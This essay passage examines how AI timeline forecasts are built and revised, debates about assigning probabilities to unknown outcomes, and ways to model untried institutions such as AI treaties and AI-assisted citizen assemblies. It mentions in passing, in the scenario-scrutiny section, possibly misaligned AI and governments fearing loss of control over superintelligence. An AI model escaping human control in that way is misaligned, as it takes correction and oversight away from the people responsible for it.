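The newer model starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It extends this trend until AI can do all of a leading company's coding. The trend can slow if computing power or staff grow more slowly, and accelerate if AI speeds up research. The model then estimates how quickly AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Finally, it simulates AI improving itself until it is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best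 people at virtually every cognitive task. Some parameter values come from data, and the authors describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

Each author then adjusts the output to reach an all-things-considered estimate, a final judgement that allows for what the model omits. Eli Lifland made these changes in December:

| Lifland's estimate | Model's output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for full coding automation | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
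| Date by which it is 90 percent likely | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of superintelligence within one year after that | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of superintelligence within three years after that | 43% | 60% |

He moved the dates later mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had also moved the earlier model's median for a similar milestone, from December 2028 to 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller adjustment for unknown mistakes this time because the new model was better tested.

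For the step from coding automation to superintelligence, he thought unknown mistakes would again slow progress on average. But the model also omitted the automation of chip production and of the wider economy, which would speed progress up, and he gave these known omissions more weight.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, kept the model's median and widened his range in both directions. He gave about a 9 percent chance to dramatic change by the end of 2026 and about a 6 percent chance to no AGI by 2050. He intuitively expected earlier dates than the model gave, but he mostly trusted the model.

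### Five years from a change of model

The two models give very different dates even when Lifland supplies the parameters for both. With median values, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, an AI much more productive than a company's best programmers, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks the five years down roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay in years |
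|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | About 1 |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 |
| New estimates of other parameters | About 1 |

About three of the five years come from the model's structure and the way it calculates AI's help with research. Without realising it, the authors had built the old model as if software did not become harder to improve as the easy gains ran out. The model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. They say that correcting the model changed their views more than all the new evidence about AI had.

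The new model gives a 9 percent chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date, compared with 50 percent, by definition, in the old model. Running the old model more times would not have revealed this difference.

A computational physicist had gone through the old model's code in mid-2025 and found other problems. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at 4.5 months. The doubling times add up to 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it started at fifteen minutes or at a nanosecond. The authors gave this curve a probability of about 40 percent and at first kept the 10 percent figure fixed.

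The physicist also fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points. They matched the data about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. When he ran the old model backwards, it implied that AI research in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. One of its authors had estimated that AI tools had sped up research by only 3 to 30 percent. Running a model backwards is an easy check, and it can expose a structural mistake years before the forecast date.

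Lifland accepted several of these points and paid the physicist a $500 bounty, but he defended the overall approach. He argued that a forecaster without data on an important factor should still make her best guess about it. Leaving out AI's help with research, for example, means assuming there is none. He also thought the least bad model was worth publishing so that others could criticise it. The physicist replied, in effect, that putting guesses through equations does not make them a forecast, and that with so few data points a more complicated model is often a worse one.

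Lifland is right that omitting a factor is also an assumption. But the physicist's two curves show that the data were consistent with very different futures, so varying the parameters of only one curve would produce ranges that were far too narrow. A modeller in this position should run models with several different structures and report how far apart their results are.

### The revisions of 2026

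AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median dates for full coding automation back towards the present, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. The time horizons METR measured had been growing faster than they expected. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he cut his estimate of the time horizon required for full automation from three years to one.

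In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to date the milestone. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident because he considered the methods independent. They are only partly independent, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, all three feed into the same larger model, and Lifland had seen results from a simpler version of one method before he set his own values.

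Brendan Halstead's adjustment in August shows how the formula relates to such judgements. His model gave a 70 percent chance of full coding automation by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He found this too confident, partly because of unknown unknowns, and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. The formula gives the same results if the model has a 20 percent chance of being unsound and, in that case, automation is 20 percent likely by 2030 and 40 percent likely by 2035 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80). Other combinations would fit too, but anyone who adjusts by intuition can do this calculation afterwards and check whether they believe the numbers it implies.

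In November, METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had previously given a 50 percent chance that such a system would arrive before 2029.

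Others drew different conclusions from the evidence of late 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google showed that AI was completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggested, and that the gap was growing. Naam's evidence concerns the tasks AI can complete, while METR's concerns the overall speed of progress at one company, so both could be right if AI speeds up research through many short tasks. But if long tasks remain difficult, benchmark trends will overstate what companies can automate.

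None of the milestones has arrived, so nobody can yet say whose adjustment was best. Lifland added less than two years to his median in December 2025, but eleven months later his forecast had moved about five years earlier. Part of that change may come from the assumption of no deliberate slowdown, which the group had not stated clearly before August. Projects often take longer than planned, which is a reason to expect some delay. But when the model's structure is in doubt, Kokotajlo's choice to widen the range in both directions seems safer than moving the median.

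### Whether the catch-all deserves a number

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think a modeller should give the catch-all a number, because her decisions will imply one anyway. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a reserve that would prevent $1 billion in losses if some unlisted disaster occurred. If it refuses and cares only about expected losses, it is acting as if the chance of such a disaster were below 1 percent.

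*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It similarly argues that risk managers often have only rough, contested probabilities from experts, and nothing better to work with when they have to choose among options that include doing nothing.

Philosophers who study unawareness, including Katie Steele, Orri Stefánsson and Anthony DiGiovanni, have raised problems with giving a probability to a catch-all hypothesis of "something else". One is that Bayesians update a hypothesis's probability according to how likely it made the evidence, and the catch-all doesn't specify how likely any evidence is. Suppose an economist gives two models 45 percent each and the catch-all 10 percent. She then observes a fall in wages that had a 20 percent chance under one model and 10 percent under the other. To update, she has to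 assume a chance for that fall under the catch-all. If she assumes 2 percent, the catch-all's probability drops from 10 percent to about 1.5 percent, but if she assumes 90 percent, it rises to 40 percent.

Bayesians can reply that much of the analysis still holds, because the first model is now twice as likely as the second whatever the economist assumes about the catch-all. In 1990, the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed comparing theories in this way so that the catch-all drops out of the calculation. But the economist wanted to know how likely it is that both models are wrong, and she can't learn that by comparing them with each other.

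Another problem is that nobody can weigh the value of an outcome that hasn't been specified. The unlisted effects of slowing AI down could be bad, such as an unforeseen war or a cure that arrives too late, but they could also be good. Ord and colleagues argue that in cases such as dropping a pencil, the unknown effects balance, because nobody knows how dropping it could destroy the world and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. DiGiovanni objects that having no reason to favour either side is different from having a reason to think they are equal. He argues that for large decisions with effects far into the future, the comparison may have no determinate answer.

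The pencil reply is convincing for pencils but much weaker for AI policy, where the options differ in ways that matter. For example, a reversible policy leaves people more chance to respond to a surprise. Such differences give some information about the catch-all without describing anything in it. Steele and Stefánsson themselves note in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them.

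Some critics would accept ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the modeller of US unemployment can say only that her model has a 10 to 30 percent chance of being unsound, and that if it is unsound, the risk is between 5 and 50 percent. The formula then gives a risk from 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.4 percent to 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.50 × 0.3 = 15.7 percent. Bayesians object that a range this wide is often no help in deciding what to do, and that its ends are as much a guess as a single number would be. Defenders of ranges answer that someone who sees the whole range knows how much of the decision rests on judgement, which they couldn't tell from the single figure of 2.8 percent.

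Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that there are no similar past events to count and no established theory to calculate from, so a probability of AI catastrophe is a feeling expressed as a number. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much either. Forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the error, so if a disaster does not happen, a forecaster who said 1 percent loses 0.0001 points and one who said 0.1 percent loses 0.000001. Their scores are almost the same even though their estimates differ tenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government needs reasons its citizens can examine before it restricts what they do, and that a number can hide the lack of such reasons.

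The academic literature gives them some support. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little justification, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would become unavoidable. They want researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how companies and institutions actually use AI.

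Bayesians would answer, correctly, that a government that ignores these probabilities has still made a bet, but this doesn't make the estimates any better. Another common worry is that a tiny probability of a large enough disaster could justify banning almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works only if people should take those probabilities seriously, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

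The two sides disagree less when the number is used to test a decision. As Ord and colleagues did for the collider, the modeller can ask how large the unknown part would have to be to change what someone does. Suppose officials would expand unemployment insurance if the chance of unemployment above 10 percent were more than 5 percent. The model puts that chance at 1 percent, and the officials think there is a 20 percent chance that the model is unsound. They would expand the insurance only if the chance of such high unemployment, given an unsound model, exceeded (0.05 − 0.008) / 0.2 = 21 percent. Officials who disagree about whether that figure is 2 percent or 15 percent don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both are below 21. If they think it could be anywhere from 1 to 60 percent, this calculation can't settle the decision.

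## Modelling a system of government that has never been tried

Many scenarios of life after AGI end well because of an institution nobody has built, such as a world council that controls AI or a fund that pays everyone a share of the income from machines. A speculative mechanism is a cause or institution that has never operated at the scale a model assumes. For example, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, so a small dividend is a tested mechanism. It becomes speculative when a model assumes that most of a country lives on it.

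A utopian system of government is especially hard to model. It has never been tried at scale, so modellers have no data from which to estimate its effects. People would also adapt to it. Hardly anyone has a reason to corrupt a trial with 200 volunteers, but once the same system hands out billions of dollars, lobbyists and criminals will look for ways to exploit its rules. Supporters often describe the system by its intended benefits, which makes it hard to ask whether it would produce them.

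### When the benefit is part of the definition

Suppose a modeller wants to know whether "wise global coordination" would protect people from dangerous AI. She gives it a score *W* between 0 and 1 and writes:

expected harm = danger × (1 − *W*)

With *W* at 0.9, wise coordination prevents 90 percent of the harm in her model. But *W* means only the share of harm that coordination prevents, so the output repeats her input. The word "wise" causes the same problem in a prose scenario, because nobody would call a council wise after it had allowed a catastrophe.

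To check for this mistake, she can ask whether the model allows things to go badly even when the institution is fully in place. If it doesn't, she needs to replace *W* with things that could exist without the good outcome. Suppose five countries sign a treaty that limits AI training. Each has a 10 percent chance of cheating in any year, and inspectors catch half the cheats. Each country then has a 5 percent chance a year of cheating unnoticed, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 percent a year. Over ten years it is 92 percent, if the chances stay the same and are independent. If inspectors caught 90 percent of cheats, the ten-year figure would be about 40 percent.

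These numbers are invented, but the model now allows the treaty to fail even if every country has signed it. It also shows what the result depends on, which *W* did not.

### Popper, Gaus and the defenders of utopia

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued against what he called utopian engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He preferred piecemeal engineering, in which a government changes one institution at a time to remove a recognised evil and then watches what happens. A government can repair a new health insurance scheme that fails, but if it changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. A blueprint also requires concentrated power, and powerful people tend to silence the complaints that would help them learn what is going wrong.

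Popper added in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that when people don't fit a new society, its planners are tempted to reshape the people. The planners can then blame any remaining misery on people who have not yet changed enough, so no result can show that the plan has failed. The equation with *W* has the same circularity.

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus made a more formal argument in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures possible societies as points on a landscape, where similar societies are close together and more just ones are higher up. He argues that we understand societies like our own fairly well but know less about more distant ones, and that the ideal is usually far away.

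Gaus borrows from biology a way to describe such landscapes. Suppose a society has ten institutions that can each take two forms, which gives 1,024 possible societies. If the institutions do not affect one another, the landscape has a single peak, and reformers who improve one institution at a time will reach it even without knowing what it looks like. If the value of each institution depends on all the others in a random way, there are about 93 peaks on average (1,024 / 11), and these reformers will probably get stuck on a minor one, which is a problem for Popper. An ideal would help reformers on this second landscape, but it is also hardest to identify there, because one unforeseen detail can change the value of everything else.

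Reformers may then have to choose between a nearby improvement and a distant ideal. Suppose today's society scores 50 for justice, and a modest reform would raise it to 60. The ideal scores 100, but a failed attempt to reach it would leave society at 30. Attempting the ideal is better on average only if the chance of success exceeds (60 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 43 percent. Gaus doubts that anyone knows enough about a distant society to make such a judgement. The "tyranny" in his title is that people who pursue an ideal may give up improvements they could have had.

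Defenders of ideals reply that reform needs a direction. The philosopher John Rawls thought that without an ideal, people dealing with present injustices lack an aim. Cave (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in *Principles for a New Utopianism*. The essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for ideas about a world with AGI that was started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind but does not speak for Google. Cave argues that if AGI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want, and that averting an apocalypse is not enough. He proposes a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope, with the turmoil of the twentieth century in mind.

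Cave's premise weakens Gaus's argument, which relies on people having a familiar option close to their present society. If AGI makes society very different whatever anyone does, people have to choose between unfamiliar societies. But they know no more about those societies than Gaus thought, so Cave's premise supports comparing several of them more than it supports trusting a description of any one.

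Other defenders argue that refusing to consider alternatives protects the present order. McManus (2026), in *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, reviews a book by David Albertson and Jason Blakely that finds this argument in Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516). A lawyer in *Utopia* says that only brutal punishment can preserve order, and a traveller answers that England drives poor people to theft and then punishes them for it. The lawyer would have called himself a realist, but England has since stopped executing thieves and abandoned the doctrine of the divine right of kings.

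This shows that people can be badly wrong about what is realistic, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can design a distant society. More's imaginary island also abolished private property, kept slaves and required permits for travel, so a list of the changes he got right exaggerates his foresight. Parliament ended hanging for theft piecemeal, as Popper recommended, by removing the death penalty from one offence after another in the early nineteenth century. As McManus acknowledges, many on the left have doubted utopias too. Karl Marx mocked them as recipes for the cookshops of the future.

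Visions of the future can influence policy even when nobody models them. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three texts about AI: one from people who fear human extinction, one from people who want to accelerate the technology, and one from critics of its present harms. They argue that each camp narrows the policies people consider. The first pushes for central control, the second rejects regulation, and some in the third see reform as futile. One text per camp is weak evidence, but their argument is another reason to model more than one vision.

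Popper and Gaus worried mainly about people who try to build an ideal society. Modelling one carries much less risk and can even serve Popper's purpose, since it may expose a mistake before anyone has to live with it. This works only if the ideal society can fail in the model.

### A procedure for modelling an untried institution

1. Describe the working parts: who decides what, what information they use, and who enforces the decision. Use words that leave open whether it works.
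2. Grade the evidence for each part by the highest level at which people have tested it: theory, laboratory, pilot or national use.
3. Specify the path from today's institutions to the new one, and name those who could block it.
4. Enter the mechanism as a switch that the reader can turn off while the other assumptions stay the same.
5. Run the case in which a country adopts the mechanism and it fails.

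Existing institutions can partly block a new one. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens drawn by lot wrote 149 proposals for cutting emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but he rejected three, and the government and parliament then weakened many of the others. A model in which the citizens' proposals lead directly to lower emissions omits the politicians who can reject or weaken them.

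In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, a modeller could add transfers large enough to restore office workers' lost income and then report that AI leaves them no worse off. With the switch, readers could see that this result comes entirely from the transfers.

A model that treats a new institution as either "on" or "off" leaves out the case where it is adopted and then fails. This can be worse than never adopting it, because the new institution may have replaced something that worked. Suppose office workers' income without AI is 100, AI cuts it to 69, and existing unemployment insurance raises it to 79. A new national fund would restore the full 100, but the government would abolish the insurance to pay for it. If the fund then collapsed, these workers would be left with 69, less than if the government had kept the insurance. The fund is better for them on average only if its chance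 of success is above (79 − 69) / (100 − 69), or about 32 percent.

### Grading AI-assisted deliberation

Suppose that in a utopian scenario, an assembly of citizens chosen by lot is in charge of a country's laws, and an AI helps them find wording they can agree on. Researchers and governments have tested some parts of this system.

There is laboratory evidence for the AI's part. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested a system called the Habermas Machine on small groups in Britain. Members wrote down their opinions on a divisive question, such as immigration or the minimum wage. The system drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and picked the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

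More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. These effects are modest, and professional mediators might have done better than the ordinary participants who filled that role. The study measured agreement, not the quality of decisions. No law depended on the result, so nobody had a reason to manipulate it.

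Taiwan provides evidence from real politics. From 2015, the vTaiwan project used software called Polis to collect opinions on issues such as how to regulate Uber. Users voted on one another's statements, and the software grouped people who voted alike and highlighted statements that were popular in every group. By 2018, vTaiwan had covered 26 issues, and its organisers said about 80 percent had led to government action. But the government could ignore the results, and nobody knows what it would have done without them.

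Ireland has used a citizens' assembly, without AI, to advise on a national decision. In 2017, the assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. Voters made the final decision in a 2018 referendum, in which 66.4 percent agreed to remove the ban from the constitution.

| Working part | Highest grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens drawn by lot give advice | National use | Ireland, 2016–2018 |
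| Software finds points of agreement among many people | National use, advice only | vTaiwan |
| AI drafts statements a small group can accept | Laboratory | Habermas Machine |
| The assembly makes all of a country's laws | Theory | None at this scale |
| The AI stays neutral when billions of dollars are at stake | Theory | None |

The whole system can't be graded higher than the weakest part it needs, which here is supported only by theory. Describing the system as "tested in Ireland and Taiwan" would credit all of it with the evidence for its best-tested parts.

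A policy that succeeds in a pilot can fail when a different organisation runs it. An experiment in 192 Kenyan schools tested hiring extra teachers on short contracts. Pupils' test scores rose when a charity ran the programme but not when the government did, partly because of resistance from the teachers' union. The design was the same in both cases, so the grade for a pilot should record who ran it as well as whether it worked.

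### Scenario scrutiny

Grades measure how a mechanism has performed so far, but not how governments and companies would respond to it on a larger scale. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a policy proposal test it by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

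The essay lists six weaknesses that the test can expose:

| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| An appeal to values with no content | "Democratic, multinational development of AGI", with no account of what that means in practice |
| A bad analogy | Retraining workers for jobs that AGI can also do |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI by a year, with no plan for that year |
| Actors who ignore their incentives | Countries that sign a treaty and never look for a way out |
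| Inconsistency | A treaty that depends on inspection technology nobody has developed |
| Missing the main problem | Liability law as the answer to a race between companies with possibly misaligned AI |

The inconsistency in the table comes from the group's own work. While drafting a scenario in which the United States and China pause AI development, its members realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

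*AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, includes a proposal called Plan A to which the test can be applied. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from Faster, Please!, describes Plan A as a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. In that scenario, real GDP grows by 50 percent in 2032 and by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. If output doubled in each of the five years after 2032, it would be 1.5 × 2^5 = 48 times as large in 2037 as in 2031.

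Both governments then have far more money, some of which they could spend on secret AI projects. Suppose a government values a secret lead at 100 points and being caught at minus 50. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 100 / 150, or two thirds. But if the government fears losing control of superintelligence, it might value the lead at only 20, and a 29 percent chance of being caught would deter it. The plan therefore depends on what leaders believe about the danger as well as on the quality of inspections.

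The deal would also need lasting political support. If the two countries signed it before 2032, it would face at least two American presidential elections before 2040, when most Americans no longer had jobs. If the deal had an 80 percent chance of surviving each election, it would have a 64 percent chance of surviving both. These problems don't refute Plan A, but its supporters need to explain how inspectors would catch most cheating and why voters without jobs would keep supporting the deal.

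Faster, Please! rejects the scenario for a different reason. It calls the growth and employment figures absurd and suggests that one absurd premise may be grounds for dismissing everything else. That goes too far, because a deal to delay superintelligence might work equally well with growth of 5 percent, or even better, since there would be less money for secret projects. As AI Futures Project acknowledges, a scenario doesn't show which of its details the conclusion depends on. A modeller can test the growth rate by changing it and checking whether the deal still holds.

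One reader of the AI Futures Project essay objected that leaders often act out of ego or on a whim, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. The essay says that actors don't always serve their own interests, but that writers should explain why when they don't. A modeller could add a run in which a leader abandons the deal out of wounded pride.

Passing the test is only a minimum. The essay compares the test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint, which helps rule out bad bids but doesn't prove that any bid deserves the contract. The essay also warns that writers can become too attached to one scenario, so a proposal should work in many others.

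### A decentralised future

Plan A relies on two powerful governments. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes emerging technologies, has published a scenario with a very different structure, called the d/acc pathway, for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. In it, tools for coordination drive progress in science, government and infrastructure, with an emphasis on technologies that protect people. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts, then wrote this scenario and a second one in which people get many of AGI's benefits from controllable tools with little autonomy.

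They present each scenario as plausible under specific conditions. They worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about each scenario's milestones, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. This is a good way to examine the path to each future, because outsiders can dispute one step without judging the whole vision. But even perfect forecasts of the milestones wouldn't show whether people would be better off after society reached them all.

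One of the people interviewed, Kevin Owocki, co-founded Gitcoin, a platform that has used a decentralised way of paying for public goods since 2019. Under this method, called quadratic funding, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets 100² = $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from a shared fund. If one person gives $100, the project gets 10² = $100 and no subsidy. The formula therefore rewards projects that many people support. (In practice, the platform scales the subsidies down to fit the money it has.)

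The formula has elegant theory behind it, but people adapt their behaviour to exploit it. A donor who opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each can collect the $9,900 alone, so Gitcoin has had to develop checks against fake accounts. Gitcoin's use of the method counts as a pilot, and a country that distributed its research budget this way would attract much more determined fraud, especially if AI could run thousands of convincing fake citizens.

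Several people interviewed for the d/acc scenario build such systems, including Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who coined the term d/acc. They know the components well but are less likely than opponents to imagine how those components would fail together. The most important failure to model may be one in which every tool works but no central authority can stop a single group from building something catastrophic.

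### Policies that might work in several scenarios

Proposals that sound less utopian can also be speculative. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), another DeepMind Institute essay, evaluates eleven economic policies on welfare, people's agency, feasibility and durability across scenarios. Durability matters most when nobody knows how disruptive AI will be. Job retraining, for example, may help if AI displaces a few occupations, but not if AI can also do the jobs people retrain for.

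*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, compares 24 policies in conditions that range from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends introducing policies in phases, with a negative income tax at the centre. This tax pays people whose earnings are low and reduces the payment as they earn more. For example, the state might pay $15,000 a year to someone with no earnings and reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so that it stops when earnings reach $30,000. The same formula works whether one in ten people or nine in ten are without a job.

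The payments are durable only if their funding is. In a country of 200 million adults, paying the full amount to 10 percent of them costs $300 billion a year, and paying it to 90 percent costs $2.7 trillion. A tax on wages might cover the smaller bill, but if 90 percent of adults received the full amount, there would be few wages left to tax. A single rating for the whole policy could hide this problem, so a modeller should rate the payments and their funding separately. The rating for a tax on capital should take into account whether the state could still collect it.

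The evidence for the payments is also better than the evidence for the funding. The United States ran large trials of negative income taxes between 1968 and 1982, and participants generally worked somewhat less. The paper used an automated multi-agent method to evaluate the policies. This lets researchers compare many combinations, but no evaluator, human or artificial, has observed an economy without labour, so even a high score for that case is theoretical.

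Anthropic's policy proposals become more tentative the further they go beyond what governments have tried. If unemployment reached 10 percent, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give priority to expanding unemployment insurance, which many countries already have. For unprecedented unemployment, it suggests that basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared ownership might be needed, but says the company is less certain about the right answers. RAND recommends piloting basic income and shorter working weeks before a crisis makes deliberation impossible. Pilots could provide better evidence about these policies, although the Lucas critique implies that people may respond differently to permanent payments than to temporary ones.

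### From 0.6 to 36 percent

After all this work, someone will still ask how likely the utopian system is to succeed. Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 10 to 50 percent chance that a country will adopt it. If the country does, she thinks there is a 20 to 80 percent chance that it will work as designed, and if it works, a 30 to 90 percent chance that it will last. To get the overall probability, she multiplies the three:

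- lowest: 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent
- highest: 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.36, or 36 percent

The highest figure is sixty times the lowest, but either extreme requires all three probabilities to be at the same end of their ranges. If the probabilities varied independently and evenly, nine results in ten would fall between about 2 and 20 percent, which is still a tenfold range. They may not be independent, though, because someone who is optimistic about adoption is often optimistic about the rest.

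A single middle figure, such as 9 percent, would also combine questions that matter to different people. A legislature deciding whether to adopt the system needs to know what would happen if it did, rather than how likely it is to do so. The chance that the system then works and lasts is between 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 percent and 0.80 × 0.90 = 72 percent. For the fund that replaced unemployment insurance, success had to be more than 32 percent likely, which is well inside this range. The legislators would therefore learn more from a pilot that narrowed the 20 to 80 percent range than from a better forecast of their own vote.

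The overall figure also doesn't show the risk of harm. The chance that a country adopts the system and it then fails to work or to last is between 0.10 × (1 − 0.72) = 2.8 percent and 0.50 × (1 − 0.06) = 47 percent. At the upper end, this failure is far more likely than success, and it may leave people worse off than if the country had never adopted the system.

It is not always good for a system of government to last. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, to keep options open. An expiry date makes a good system less likely to last, but it also limits the damage from a bad one. A modeller who counts every expiry as a failure would miss that benefit.

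Modellers can avoid much of this confusion by reporting a conditional result, such as "If a country adopts this system, and it works as designed and lasts, poverty falls by half." Critics can check that claim against the model's equations even if they disagree about how likely each of the three conditions is. A donor choosing between this system and another cause needs an overall probability, which she can get by multiplying her own estimates for the three conditions, provided the modeller has kept them separate.

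## Telling readers what the model does not know

A report on a model has to separate the result, the assumptions it depends on, the spread from uncertain parameters, the known omissions, and the modellers' confidence in the model itself. Readers use these differently. A reader who doubts an assumption can ask the modellers to change it and rerun the model, but if readers learn that the modellers barely trust the model, they should look for other evidence.

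The modeller who found a 1 percent chance of US unemployment above 10 percent could report it like this (the assumptions, spread and omissions are invented):

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | A 1 percent chance within four years |
| Assumptions it depends on | Firms adopt AI no faster than they adopted earlier software |
| Spread from parameters | 0.4 to 3 percent |
| Known omissions | A financial crisis; lower spending by people who lose their jobs |
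| Confidence in the model | A 20 percent chance that it is unsound, in which case the risk is about 10 percent |

Her own estimate of the risk, after allowing for the chance that her model was unsound, was 2.8 percent. If she published only the spread, readers would think 3 percent was close to the worst case, but she thinks the risk is 10 percent if the model is unsound.

### Two scales at the climate panel

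The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent. Confidence ranges from very low to very high, depending on how much good evidence there is and how much experts agree.

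Two coins show why the panel needs both a probability and a level of confidence. Someone has tossed the first coin 10,000 times and got heads half the time. The second is bent, and nobody has tossed it or knows which side the bend favours. A gambler might give heads a 50 percent chance for either coin, but she would have high confidence in that figure for the first coin and low confidence in it for the second.

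In its 2021 report, the panel projected with medium confidence that the sea would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists poorly understand how ice sheets collapse. The panel uses the term "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" for a description of how a severe outcome like this could physically happen, without a precise probability.

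The 2007 report had handled the same gap less well. Its highest projection was 0.59 metres, but the range left out any future acceleration in ice flow. The panel stated this omission beside the figures, yet many people still read 0.59 metres as a ceiling. The 2021 report gave the omission its own height, which made it much harder to overlook.

Readers also tend to misinterpret the panel's probability terms. David Budescu and colleagues tested the terms in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, so they understood "very likely" as well below 90 percent. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numbers appeared next to the words.

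### A list of what nobody could quantify

The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union on food risks, published guidance on uncertainty in 2018. Its assessors have to look for every source of uncertainty, express the combined effect as a probability or a range as far as they can, and list whatever they could not include. Their conclusion is then conditional on what they assumed about those items. If they can't give even an approximate probability, they should say so and avoid words like "unlikely" that imply one.

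Suppose assessors are 95 percent certain that a sweetener is harmless at a given dose, but they have no data on infants and assume that infants absorb it as adults do. A regulator who sees only the 95 percent figure might approve the sweetener for baby food. If the assessors also list the missing data and their assumption, the regulator knows to ask first for a study of absorption in infants.

The guidance accepts that no list can contain unknown unknowns, so every conclusion also depends on the state of knowledge at the time. A list of twenty items can make them all look equally minor. In an economy after AGI, however, one unquantified item, such as the security of property rights, could matter more than everything the modeller quantified. She should therefore put the most damaging item first and explain what would happen to the result without it.

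### The Bank of England and its fan charts

From 1996, the Bank of England published its inflation forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands that widen into the future. The Bank intended the whole fan to contain the outcome 90 times in 100. The remaining 10% probability was a catch-all for any outcome outside the fan.

In November 2021, the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 5 percent the following spring. It reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices soared. The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. One of the twelve recommendations in his April 2024 report was to drop the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations and conveyed little that the Bank could not explain more directly. He also wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and to publish alternative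 scenarios showing how the economy and interest rates might develop if an important assumption failed.

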